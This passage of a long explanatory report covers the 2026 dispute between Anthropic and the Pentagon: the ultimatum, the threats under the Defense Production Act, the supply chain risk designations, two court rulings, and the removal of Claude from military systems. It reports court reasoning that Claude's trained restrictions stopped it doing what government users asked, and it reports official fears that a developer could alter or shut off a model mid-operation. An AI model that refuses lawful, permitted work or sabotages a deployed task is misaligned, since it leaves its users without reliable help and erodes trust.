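Any failure would probably have been legal rather than technical, though, since the model would still have worked for an officer who ignored the contract. A careful officer might have hesitated, or planners might have left Claude out of a system because they were unsure of their rights. A clause allowing emergency use without prior permission, with a report to Anthropic afterwards, might have dealt with much of this. It would not have satisfied Hegseth, whose memorandum objected to any supplier's limit on lawful use.

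### The question about the raid

The Pentagon also worried that Anthropic might stop supplying it. An Anthropic executive had contacted Palantir about Claude's role in the January raid in Venezuela. The Palantir executive who handled the inquiry took it as disapproval and reported it to the Pentagon, according to Fortune (2026). Michael wrote in his March memorandum that the contract with the prime contractor clearly permitted the use Anthropic's leaders had questioned.

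This alarmed the Pentagon. If a supplier questions something that its contract allows, the customer may reasonably wonder whether it will supply the next model. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports Michael's recollection of when defence leaders realised how much they relied on Anthropic and what losing access might mean.

Anthropic denied the story in careful terms. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company had not discussed Claude's use in specific operations with the Pentagon, and had not raised concerns with industry partners "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters". This does not rule out a conversation with Palantir that one side considered technical and the other did not. The district court could not tell from the government's record whether the executive had been asking about Claude's abilities, the law or morality. Michael did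 not identify anything Anthropic did to stop the use. Before the Pentagon acted against the company, Amodei had told officials that Anthropic did not object to the use.

Anthropic's broader response to concerns about supply was to offer to help the Pentagon move off its models. Amodei made the offer repeatedly in the emails and again in public on 26 February, when he promised to avoid "any disruption to ongoing military planning, operations, or other critical missions". On 5 March he added that Anthropic would provide its models at nominal cost, with support from its engineers, for as long as the move took and the government allowed. A company planning to cut off its customer would be unlikely to do this. But the offer was not a contract, and a worried buyer would have wanted a written commitment with a date.

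### The ultimatum of 24 February

Hegseth summoned Amodei to the Pentagon on 24 February. The meeting lasted less than an hour and the atmosphere was cold, according to a New York Times account that The Decoder summarised. But by Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute in the California case, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He also said that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over it.

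Hegseth then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February (5:01 in press reports) to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk. That designation is a formal finding that a supplier's product could be used to subvert government systems, and it allows the government to exclude the supplier. Hegseth said he would also stop the Pentagon's partners and other agencies from working with Anthropic. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without its restrictions.

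### What the Defense Production Act could force

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the president direct private industry for national defence. Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I, which contains the Act's powers to compel companies. President Biden had applied the Act to AI under a different title, but only to make companies report on their training and testing.

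Rozenshtein explains that Title I contains two different powers. The first lets the president require a company to fill a government order before its others. For an AI lab, this would mean giving the Pentagon the same model as everyone else, only sooner. Governments do this regularly, including for software. The second lets the president make a capable company accept a contract, and lets him allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. This goes much further, and presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War.

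According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president can use this power only if he finds that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot meet its needs in another way without badly disrupting the civilian market. These tests suit physical materials such as aluminium better than software, since giving the Pentagon another copy of Claude takes only some computing power from other customers. Hegseth's remark about having many other vendors would not have helped the government show scarcity.

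Whether the Act could have forced Anthropic's hand depends on what the government asked for.

#### Changing the terms

The simpler demand was for the same Claude without the usage policy. The government could argue that this is the same product because the parameters would be identical, and that the allocation power lets the president set the conditions of supply. Anthropic could answer that the limits are part of what it sells, because it has never offered a model without a usage policy. The regulations also let a company refuse a priority order if the buyer will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment", unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise.

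Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power favours the government in this argument, although he cites another lawyer, Charlie Bullock, who considers neither side's case "a slam dunk". Changing the terms would also have given the Pentagon most of what it wanted on classified networks, where Anthropic's limits were mainly contractual.

#### Changing the model

A demand that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its safety training would have been much harder to defend. A retrained model looks like a new product, and by default the regulations let a company refuse orders for an item it does not supply. Some agencies have claimed they can compel a company to make things it doesn't normally make. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, replies that Congress would have said so clearly if it had meant to grant that power. The government could have pointed to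 the Act's definition of "services", which includes developing a critical technology item.

The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused in one case, finding that Congress had chosen not to give the government that power. The FBI was relying on a much vaguer statute, so the Pentagon would have started from a stronger position. But forced retraining would also have raised a free speech question. If a lab's choices in training a model are a form of expression, an order to change them may compel the company to express values it rejects. The Supreme Court has protected some similar choices by social media platforms, but several justices doubted how far that protection extends.

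The Act might have let the government remove Anthropic's contract terms, but it probably could not have been used to make the company rebuild Claude. Anthropic would still have had to take the risk of either order seriously, because disobeying one is a crime. Bullock expected Anthropic to comply under protest and ask a court for a temporary restraining order. The threat alone could also have worked, if it had scared Anthropic into signing.

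The Pentagon never carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act. Lawfare reported that by 27 February the administration had apparently dropped the idea in favour of the designation. Future administrations may be less able to make such a threat. In April a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would limit the use of Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. Congress had extended most of the Act only to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Officials were still announcing energy projects under the Act in October, as Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) shows, but those projects used its funding powers rather than its powers to compel companies.

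### Are the two threats consistent?

Amodei called the threats "inherently contradictory", since one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to national security. Rozenshtein also found them hard to reconcile, and the district court later counted the Defense Production Act threat as evidence that the Pentagon did not fear sabotage.

The government's position has some merit. A country can depend on a supplier it does not trust, which is arguably the worst kind of dependence. It might sensibly compel supply for a few months while it finds a replacement, then exclude the supplier permanently. Hegseth also presented the two measures as alternatives, so he did not have to believe that both were justified at once.

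This defence works only for the milder use of the Act, in which the Pentagon would take a copy of Claude it had already tested and use it without Anthropic's terms. The Pentagon could do that while distrusting Anthropic, but ordering a suspected saboteur to retrain the model would be reckless. Hegseth also offered to drop the matter if Anthropic signed an "all lawful uses" clause, but a signature would not have made the software any safer if Anthropic was likely to tamper with it. The threats fit together well enough as bargaining, because each gave Anthropic more reason to agree, but not as an assessment of how dangerous Anthropic was.

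### From the deadline to the "very close" email

The Pentagon sent new contract language the night before Amodei publicly refused. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the new language made "virtually no progress" and paired an apparent compromise with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will". The Pentagon did not immediately respond to the magazine. On 26 February, Amodei announced that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree, although the company was not walking away from the talks, as O'Brien (2026) reported. Michael wrote on social media that Amodei had a "God-complex" and wanted to control the military personally.

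At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump published a post ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Michael was apparently still trying to negotiate. The Decoder reported that he demanded to speak to Amodei in the last minutes before the deadline and was told that Amodei was in a meeting and needed more time. Hegseth announced the designation a little over an hour after Trump's post and called the decision final.

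The talks continued anyway. On 2 March Michael completed the memorandum that called Anthropic an "unacceptable" national security threat, and on 3 March Hegseth signed the formal designation. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract. "I think we are very close here," he wrote, adding that he was running out of time. Anthropic received the designation letter later that day.

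The government argued in court that the continued talks showed it was not punishing Anthropic for speaking out. The judge concluded instead that officials were willing to make a quiet deal after punishing the company in public. A more charitable explanation is that Michael thought the danger came from Anthropic's contract terms and hoped a signed agreement would remove it. But the government later told the same court it feared Anthropic might secretly alter Claude regardless of what the contract allowed. If Michael already had that fear on 4 March, it is unclear how he thought the new draft would address it.

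## The supply chain risk designation and the two court rulings

Between 27 February and 3 March 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, Hegseth told military contractors to stop dealing with the company, and the Pentagon formally designated it a supply chain risk. A federal court in California ruled most of these actions unlawful in August. In September, the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) upheld the part that keeps Claude out of the Pentagon.

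### The order, the post and the designations

Trump's order covered every federal agency, including those with no role in national security, and gave some a six-month phase-out period. He cited no statute, and wrote that the government would "not do business with" Anthropic again. He also threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful during the phase-out.

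A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would stop a firm that sold boots to the Army from buying Claude for its marketing department. The same post required Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, so Claude could stay on classified networks even though Hegseth was treating it as too dangerous for contractors to use in unrelated work.

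Hegseth made two formal designations on 3 March, under different laws. The first was under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, the Pentagon's own power to exclude a supplier from national security systems. The second was under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, a broader power in the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, describes this power as rarely used. According to Croxton, the government typically applies the supply chain risk label to companies it suspects of ties to hostile governments.

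A designation does much less than Hegseth's post threatened. The Justice Department told the California court that the Section 3252 designation applied only where Anthropic was a formal subcontractor on a Pentagon project, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, on the website Wiley Connect. It said contractors could keep using Claude for other customers, and could even use it under an ordinary licence to write software for a national security system, unless the Pentagon forbade it under some other authority. Contractors did not have these assurances in the first week of March, when several law firms were suggesting they reconsider their relationships with Anthropic.

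Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. According to Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026), it needed both because the D.C. Circuit has exclusive power to review some supply chain designations but, as an appeals court, generally cannot be the first court to hear other federal claims. Anthropic therefore challenged the Section 4713 designation in Washington and brought its other claims in San Francisco.

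### Two laws with different tests

In 2010, Congress passed what became Section 3252 because it was concerned that a global technology industry had left military networks open to attack. Pentagon instructions from 2012 describe the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Section 4713 gives agency heads a similar power, but Congress worded it differently. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) sets out the section's terms.

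| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Is bad intent needed? | Yes, according to the California court | No, according to the D.C. Circuit's majority; yes, according to the dissent |
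| Written findings | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same, plus the types of purchasing action the agency may take |
| Other steps | Consult procurement officials, obtain an intelligence official's risk assessment, and explain to Congress why milder measures would not work | Give the supplier notice and a chance to respond beforehand, unless an urgent national security interest requires delay |
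| Reach | The Pentagon's national security systems, including subcontracts for them | The agency's purchases of covered information technology, including subcontracts for its work |
| Reviewing court | A federal district court, then the regional appeals court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of notice |

Section 3252 does not give the supplier a hearing in advance. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California presumed this was because most hostile suppliers are foreign and have no right to a hearing under the U.S. Constitution. Congress relied on internal checks and its own oversight instead. Neither law lets a secretary bar contractors from doing unrelated business with the excluded supplier.

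The newer law is clearly broader. It does not require an adversary, and it uses "manipulate" where the older law uses "subvert". In ordinary English, "manipulate" can be innocent, as in manipulating clay, or sinister, as in manipulating a fraud victim. Much of the case in Washington depended on which sense Congress intended.

### The California judgment

Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March, suspending the president's order, Hegseth's post and the Section 3252 designation. In her final judgment on 27 August, she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim.

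#### Retaliation for speech

The First Amendment bars the government from punishing a company for speaking about public matters. Anthropic first had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have taken the same action regardless of the speech.

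Most of the evidence about motive came from the government. In his post, Hegseth complained of "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling". In the memorandum supporting the designation, Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic had "opted to publicly spat with DoW" and listed its conduct in the press among the reasons its risk level had risen. Judge Lin also noted that officials announced the punishment on social media before starting the formal process. She thought this made little sense except as a way to make an example of the company.

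The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the "all lawful uses" term quietly. This is a good argument, because Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years without any penalty, and Hegseth's ultimatum had made the designation depend on whether Anthropic signed, not on whether Amodei kept quiet. Judge Lin answered that Anthropic's limits had been in force for two years while the Pentagon cleared and praised the company. Nobody had recorded a supply chain concern until newspapers reported the dispute.

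The refusal was surely one cause of the measures. But the government had to show that it would have taken the same measures after a quiet refusal, and it is hard to believe that they would have included a ban on contractors' unrelated business.

Courts give the government more latitude when it acts as an employer or customer, because it must be able to drop people who do poor work. Judge Lin held that this latitude did not apply, since a ban across every agency, together with a boycott by private companies, goes well beyond managing a contract. She added that the government would lose even if it did apply. At the hearing, the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no when asked whether ending a contract purely to stop criticism of the president would be unconstitutional.

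#### No hearing beforehand

The Fifth Amendment normally entitles a company to notice and a chance to respond before the government takes away something it has a legal right to. An official's insult triggers this protection only if the company also loses some legal benefit, a combination lawyers call "stigma-plus". In a 1971 case, the Supreme Court applied the idea to a law that let officials post the names of "excessive" drinkers and banned anyone from selling them alcohol. Judge Lin thought the designation met the test because it labelled Anthropic an adversary and took away its right to compete for defence work.

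Michael's main fear was that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. At a hearing, the company's engineers could have explained that they had no access to deployed models, but Anthropic learned the factual basis for its designation only after it sued.

The government can skip a prior hearing in an emergency, such as when a suspected terrorist group might move its money before officials can freeze it. Judge Lin found no such urgency here. Secrecy didn't rule out a hearing either, because the government later filed its whole record on the public docket. The six-month phase-out also makes an emergency seem unlikely, although the Pentagon could argue that removing Claude overnight would have been more dangerous than phasing it out.

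#### The statute and the missing alternatives

The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic. Its lawyers argued that the court should therefore assume he had not meant it. Judge Lin took him at his word, and pointed out that the Pentagon could enforce such a ban without going to court, by quietly declining to hire contractors who ignored it.

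Michael had written that Anthropic's contract terms amounted to an "operational veto" and so met the legal definition of a supply chain risk. Judge Lin read Section 3252 as concerned with covert acts, such as planting malicious code. Openly insisting on a contract term is close to the opposite. She wrote that a vendor does not become a potential adversary when it "stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms".

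The government also predicted that a company this hostile might resort to sabotage if it did not get its way. Judges usually defer to the military on such predictions, and a defence ministry can't be expected to wait for proof. But the Pentagon offered little reason to expect sabotage beyond the dispute, and Anthropic had been offering to help it move to another supplier.

Hegseth had to find that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. He signed a statement saying so, but nothing in the record discusses an alternative. His six identical letters to congressional committees also left out the explanation the law requires.

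The obvious alternative to the designation was to stop buying Claude. The Pentagon's lawyers later objected that this would not address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. The difficulty was real, since the military got Claude mainly through other companies, but Michael had not mentioned it in his memorandum. Judge Lin noted that ordinary purchasing rules already allowed the Pentagon to restrict subcontractors, and that it had not explained why those rules were inadequate.

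Under the Pentagon's own regulations, the under secretary for intelligence should have assessed the risk. Michael, who was in charge of research and engineering, did it while negotiating the contract. He later explained that a reorganisation had given his office this responsibility. However, nobody had amended the regulations. As the negotiator, Michael was also not ideally placed to judge whether the other side was a threat to national security.

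The timing added to Judge Lin's suspicion that the official reasons were a pretext. Michael completed his four-page memorandum one business day after Hegseth had announced the outcome. On 17 March, he said in a declaration that Anthropic's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In another declaration a week later, he dropped this claim and discussed only the risk from updates.

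#### What the judgment left to the government

Judge Lin set aside the designation and Hegseth's post, and decided that an injunction should stop agencies from carrying out the unlawful measures. She rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also ruled for some agencies that had taken no relevant action or only interim steps. The Pentagon could still end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully and choose any other AI supplier.

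Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, had supported the Pentagon in the Washington case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created by a supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses". A commander does need to know in advance whether a tool will be available. That is a strong reason to buy from another supplier, which the judgment allows, but a weaker reason to treat the original one as a likely saboteur, which Section 3252 requires.

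### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Anthropic suffered an early setback in the Washington case on 8 April, when Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation while they considered it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war. In the order, which appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the judges described Anthropic's refusal as the "impetus" for the designation.

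At the hearing on 19 May, Katsas and Rao, both Trump appointees, questioned whether the court could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). On 25 September they ruled for the Pentagon, with Henderson dissenting.

#### "Manipulate" without a bad motive

Katsas, writing for the majority, focused on how Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, such as helping to make biological weapons, and to follow a set of principles the company calls a constitution. The D.C. Circuit said these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The dispute over Claude's use in an overseas operation had then left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would work when needed.

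The majority held that this fits the 2018 definition, which covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the judges as saying that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges did not question Anthropic's good intentions.

The idea behind this is sensible, because a model that refuses a lawful order in battle can endanger the soldiers relying on it even if its developer meant well. The word "adversary" also does not appear in the 2018 law, although Congress had used it in the earlier one.

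But the definition seems to cover every AI company. Developers make language models by training them, and the frontier labs all train theirs to refuse some requests. A drone maker whose software keeps its aircraft away from airports may be manipulating its product too. Anthropic differed from its competitors in that it had refused a contract term, and its ban on lethal autonomous warfare was a limit in the contract. The best-documented refusals by the model itself came from the commercial version that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used, not from the Pentagon's Claude Gov.

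#### New versions

Anthropic said it had no back door or remote "kill switch". The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour through the training of each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

This is a much better argument than Michael's original fear of interference during an operation. A military that wants the newest model every few months depends on the developer's choices with each release, even if the developer never alters a deployed copy. Testing limits the danger, but rejecting a bad version and keeping the old one conflicts with Hegseth's 30-day rule for new models.

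#### Alternatives and notice

The majority was also more lenient on the question of milder measures. It accepted Hegseth's choice of "a clean break" over a slow inquiry into every prime contractor's use of Claude. That reasoning has some force, because declining to renew Anthropic's own agreement would have left Claude in other companies' products. Still, the Pentagon could have tried telling its contractors to stop using Claude on its projects before it made a national security finding.

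Section 4713 normally requires notice before an exclusion, but Hegseth relied on the exception for urgent cases. The majority held that even if he was wrong to do so, the error was harmless because Anthropic had since made its case and lost. The Pentagon had sent Anthropic its supporting material on 19 March, Anthropic had responded, and Hegseth had refused on 3 June to reconsider. The judges also rejected the constitutional claim, holding that the need to act quickly justified a hearing after the exclusion.

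Five weeks earlier, the same court had been stricter in a case brought by Hesai, a company on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. In a passage that Judge Lin quoted, the court said it could not presume that an earlier chance to respond would have made no difference. The two decisions may be consistent, since the judges in September could point to a reconsideration that had actually taken place. But Hegseth had publicly said in February that his decision was final, and an official who has done that is unlikely to read the supplier's reply with an open mind.

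#### The refused term as the cause

The majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech, but found that Hegseth had excluded the company for turning down a term the Pentagon considered essential, and not because of that advocacy.

The D.C. Circuit set aside as irrelevant Anthropic's support for more AI regulation, which the government had indeed left unpunished for years. Judge Lin was more concerned with Anthropic's public statements about the dispute itself, which Michael had named as one of his reasons. A company that refuses a contract term on principle will usually have to explain why, so the refusal and the speech are difficult to separate. If a court counts the explanation as part of the refusal, the government can punish the company fairly freely for giving it.

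### Henderson's dissent and the rehearing petition

Judge Henderson thought the majority had misread "manipulate". The word comes at the end of a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and judges often interpret a general word by the words around it. She concluded that it covers only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, Congress did not mean the law to apply to "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

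Her reading gives the word "maliciously" a purpose. If motive never matters, Congress had little reason to specify malicious functions, because an unwanted function added with good intentions would count as manipulation anyway. The list also includes "extract data", which helps her less, since a supplier can collect data openly. The absence of the word "adversary" remains the majority's best evidence. Frazier (2026) sides with Anthropic in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, arguing that the majority relied on a dictionary for key points when Congress's own words suggest it had different threats in mind.

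Henderson also wrote that the company replacing Anthropic would have to "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summarises her as arguing that Anthropic fell within the definition of a supply chain risk. This is almost certainly a mistake, since it is the majority's position and contradicts the passages that Bot Mutiny quotes from her opinion.

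On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same three judges or by the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's claim that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even when there is no evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also argued that the ruling conflicts with Supreme Court precedent and with the California judgment. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's warning that American companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

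The court had not ruled on the petition by late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because in three major cases since 2018 the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive. But three cases are a small sample, and full-court rehearings are rare. Forecasts about this dispute also have a mixed record. Lawfare argued at the outset that the designation exceeded what the statute authorised and that Hegseth's public statements might have doomed the government's defence, which proved right in the San Francisco case but wrong in the Washington one.

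### How both rulings can stand

The rulings cover different government actions, so the Pentagon and Anthropic can obey both. According to Bot Mutiny, the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in Section 3252. The court held that those conclusions did not control its own reading of the 2018 law, which Congress had assigned to it alone. The Pentagon may therefore exclude Claude from its own purchases and from subcontracts for its work. Other agencies may buy Claude, and defence contractors may use it in work for other customers.

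Losing in California changed little for the Pentagon, because one valid designation is enough to exclude a supplier. The judgment mattered more to Anthropic, because it protected the rest of the company's business.

The constitutional findings are harder to reconcile, because both courts were applying the same First and Fifth Amendments. They disagreed about why the government acted and whether it had time to hear Anthropic first. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Judge Lin was also judging the president's order and the attempted boycott, which are much stronger evidence of a wish to punish than a purchasing decision is. But both designations drew on Michael's memorandum, and the two courts interpreted it differently. The government had appealed the March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, but both sides then agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C.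 Circuit had ruled. If the Ninth Circuit agrees with Judge Lin, the Supreme Court will have more reason to step in.

Under the California judgment, a government customer whose supplier refuses a contract term can buy from another supplier and say publicly that the refusal is the reason. It cannot call an honest refusal sabotage under Section 3252, order private companies to boycott the supplier, or use a government-wide ban to punish the supplier for what it said.

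The D.C. Circuit's ruling allows agencies considerably more. An agency head who wants a supplier to drop a restriction can point to behaviour that the supplier trained into the product, find that this behaviour threatens national security, and exclude the supplier even from other companies' contracts with the agency. The law still requires written findings, which a court can review, but the majority demanded little evidence about alternatives. CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, calls the result "troubling" in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) and warns of greater uncertainty for contractors.

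The ruling may also affect how labs design their limits. The majority relied heavily on restrictions built into Claude, so a lab that wants to keep a restriction might be legally safer putting it only in the contract. This would be a strange outcome for safety, because Anthropic cannot enforce its contract on the Pentagon's systems. This approach might not protect the lab anyway, because the majority also took into account the uncertainty that Anthropic's contract terms had caused.

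### What the penalty could cost Anthropic

Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million over two years. The company told the California court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars" and eliminate 50 to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients. If "multiple billions" means at least $2 billion, the loss it feared in 2026 alone was at least ten times the agreement's maximum value. A supplier deciding whether to refuse a term would need to give much more weight to this wider loss than to the value of the contract.

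Most of the difference comes from other customers. More than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic about the measures, and investors raised similar concerns. One partner that had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence. Trade associations told the court of "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray".

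The estimate comes from Anthropic, which was asking for an injunction and had an incentive to describe the harm as severe. The government argued that the measures had done little harm, citing reports of revenue growth from April and June and a rise in the company's valuation.

Judge Lin gave this evidence little weight because her March injunction had already suspended the president's order, Hegseth's post and the Section 3252 designation. Those were the measures most likely to deter ordinary business customers, and they had been in force for less than a month.

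Neither court suspended the Section 4713 designation, so the growth reported in April and June suggests that Anthropic could expand while the designation was in force. That growth does not show what a lasting boycott would have done, and it was reported before the D.C. Circuit's ruling. After the ruling, Blank Rome lawyers advised government contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The ruling does not require contractors to stop entirely, but one that does a lot of business with the Pentagon and spends little on Claude may decide that working out exactly what the ban covers isn't worth the legal fees.

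## Removing Claude from government systems

On 9 March 2026, the day Anthropic filed its two lawsuits, senior military leaders received an order to remove the company's products from their systems within 180 days. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, had signed it on 6 March, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Accounts that date the order to 5 March probably refer to the formal designation, which the Pentagon announced that day. Davies told officials to start with systems that support critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and missile defence. Her instruction doesn't mean that Claude was running inside a nuclear weapons system. She may have listed the systems where nobody wanted to take a risk.

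The order also covered contractors' work for the Pentagon. Alper (2026) reported in *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* that procurement officials had 30 days to notify the contractors, who then had to certify by the deadline that they had complied.

Davies allowed exemptions "in rare and extraordinary circumstances", and only she could grant them. A unit had to show that it needed Claude for a mission-critical activity with "no viable alternative", and submit a plan for managing the risk. The rule is sensible for a customer that can't switch immediately, but odd for a product that might sabotage an operation, because it lets units keep using Claude where sabotage would do the most damage.

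### Finding Claude

The first step was to find out where Claude was being used. This was probably manageable for the military's own classified work, because the military got the model mainly through Palantir. It was harder for contractors. An engineer at an aircraft company might use one supplier's coding tool that sends requests to Claude through another supplier's cloud, and the aircraft company's invoices would name only the first supplier. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) points out that software companies subcontract to each other so much that users may not know an application depends on Anthropic.

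Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, told Alper that contractors might also struggle to show that their software contained no open-source code from Anthropic. Closing an account does not remove code already in a product. A careful contractor would also have wondered about code Claude had written for it.

The government's statements did not make clear whether contractors could still use Claude on defence work. Its lawyers told the California court that contractors could still write some defence software with Claude, but Davies's order was to stop using all Anthropic products on Pentagon work. A company that has to sign a certificate will usually follow the stricter instruction.

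### Choosing a replacement

The Pentagon began testing other models three days after Hegseth's announcement of 27 February. It recruited 25 "power users" of its AI tools from five regional commands around the world. They tried models from OpenAI and Google, among others, on a platform separate from Maven, according to The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026), a Bloomberg report. The senior official who described the tests would not share scores or rankings.

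A trial like this can show which model experienced staff like working with, but it is too small to find rare mistakes reliably. Suppose a model makes a serious error once in every 1,000 answers. If 25 people each ask it 20 questions, there is about a 61% chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) that none of the 500 answers contains such an error. Power users are also better than most people at getting useful answers from an unfamiliar model, so the trial may make each candidate look easier to adopt than it is.

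Despite the early start, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said on 17 March that it would take more than a month just to begin moving off the Anthropic products in use in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). On 1 May the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies to put their AI on classified networks, according to Martin's *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (2026). An eighth company joined soon after.

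### Rewriting prompts and software

Replacing Claude in Maven required changes to the software as well as a new model. Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026) cites two people familiar with the matter who said Maven's language features relied on multiple prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's technology. One of them said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software. Reuters could not find out how long that would take.

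In a workflow of this kind, a stored prompt might tell the model to read an intelligence report and return the location, date and type of each vehicle in a fixed format, so that another program can put them on a map. A new model may extract these details equally well but write the date differently, or add a sentence of explanation that the mapping program cannot read. Somebody has to find each failure and fix either the prompt or the program. Swapping the model itself could therefore be simple, as a source told Scientific American, and still leave the people who maintained the workflows with months of work.

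In the power users' tests, the models also responded differently to identical prompts, and users got the best results by varying the wording for each model. Maintaining a second supplier therefore takes more work than it first appears. A headquarters with 40 stored prompts and three approved models has 120 combinations to test, and 40 more each time one of the labs releases a new version.

The Pentagon has not published the cost of replacing Claude. Reuters puts the potential value of Palantir's Maven-related contracts with the Pentagon and other security agencies at more than $1 billion. The cost of replacing Claude would be much lower, consisting mostly of engineers' time, testing and slower work while people learn the new tools.

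While Palantir was replacing the model, the Pentagon increased its commitment to the company. In March it reportedly made Maven a "program of record", which makes the system easier to adopt across the military, according to Semafor's *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI system* (2026). Keeping Maven may well have helped the changeover, since users could keep the same maps and menus while the model behind them changed. The Pentagon also reduced its dependence on one AI lab by relying more on one prime contractor.

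### Testing and fresh approval

Reports about how quickly the Pentagon can approve software are hard to reconcile. Lauren Kahn, the former Pentagon official, told Scientific American in March that software changes there could be "excruciating" and that even installing Microsoft Office took "months and months and months". In August an anonymous official told the New York Times that the Pentagon had recently started using a version of Google's Gemini four days after its commercial release. The Philadelphia Inquirer published that article as *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026).

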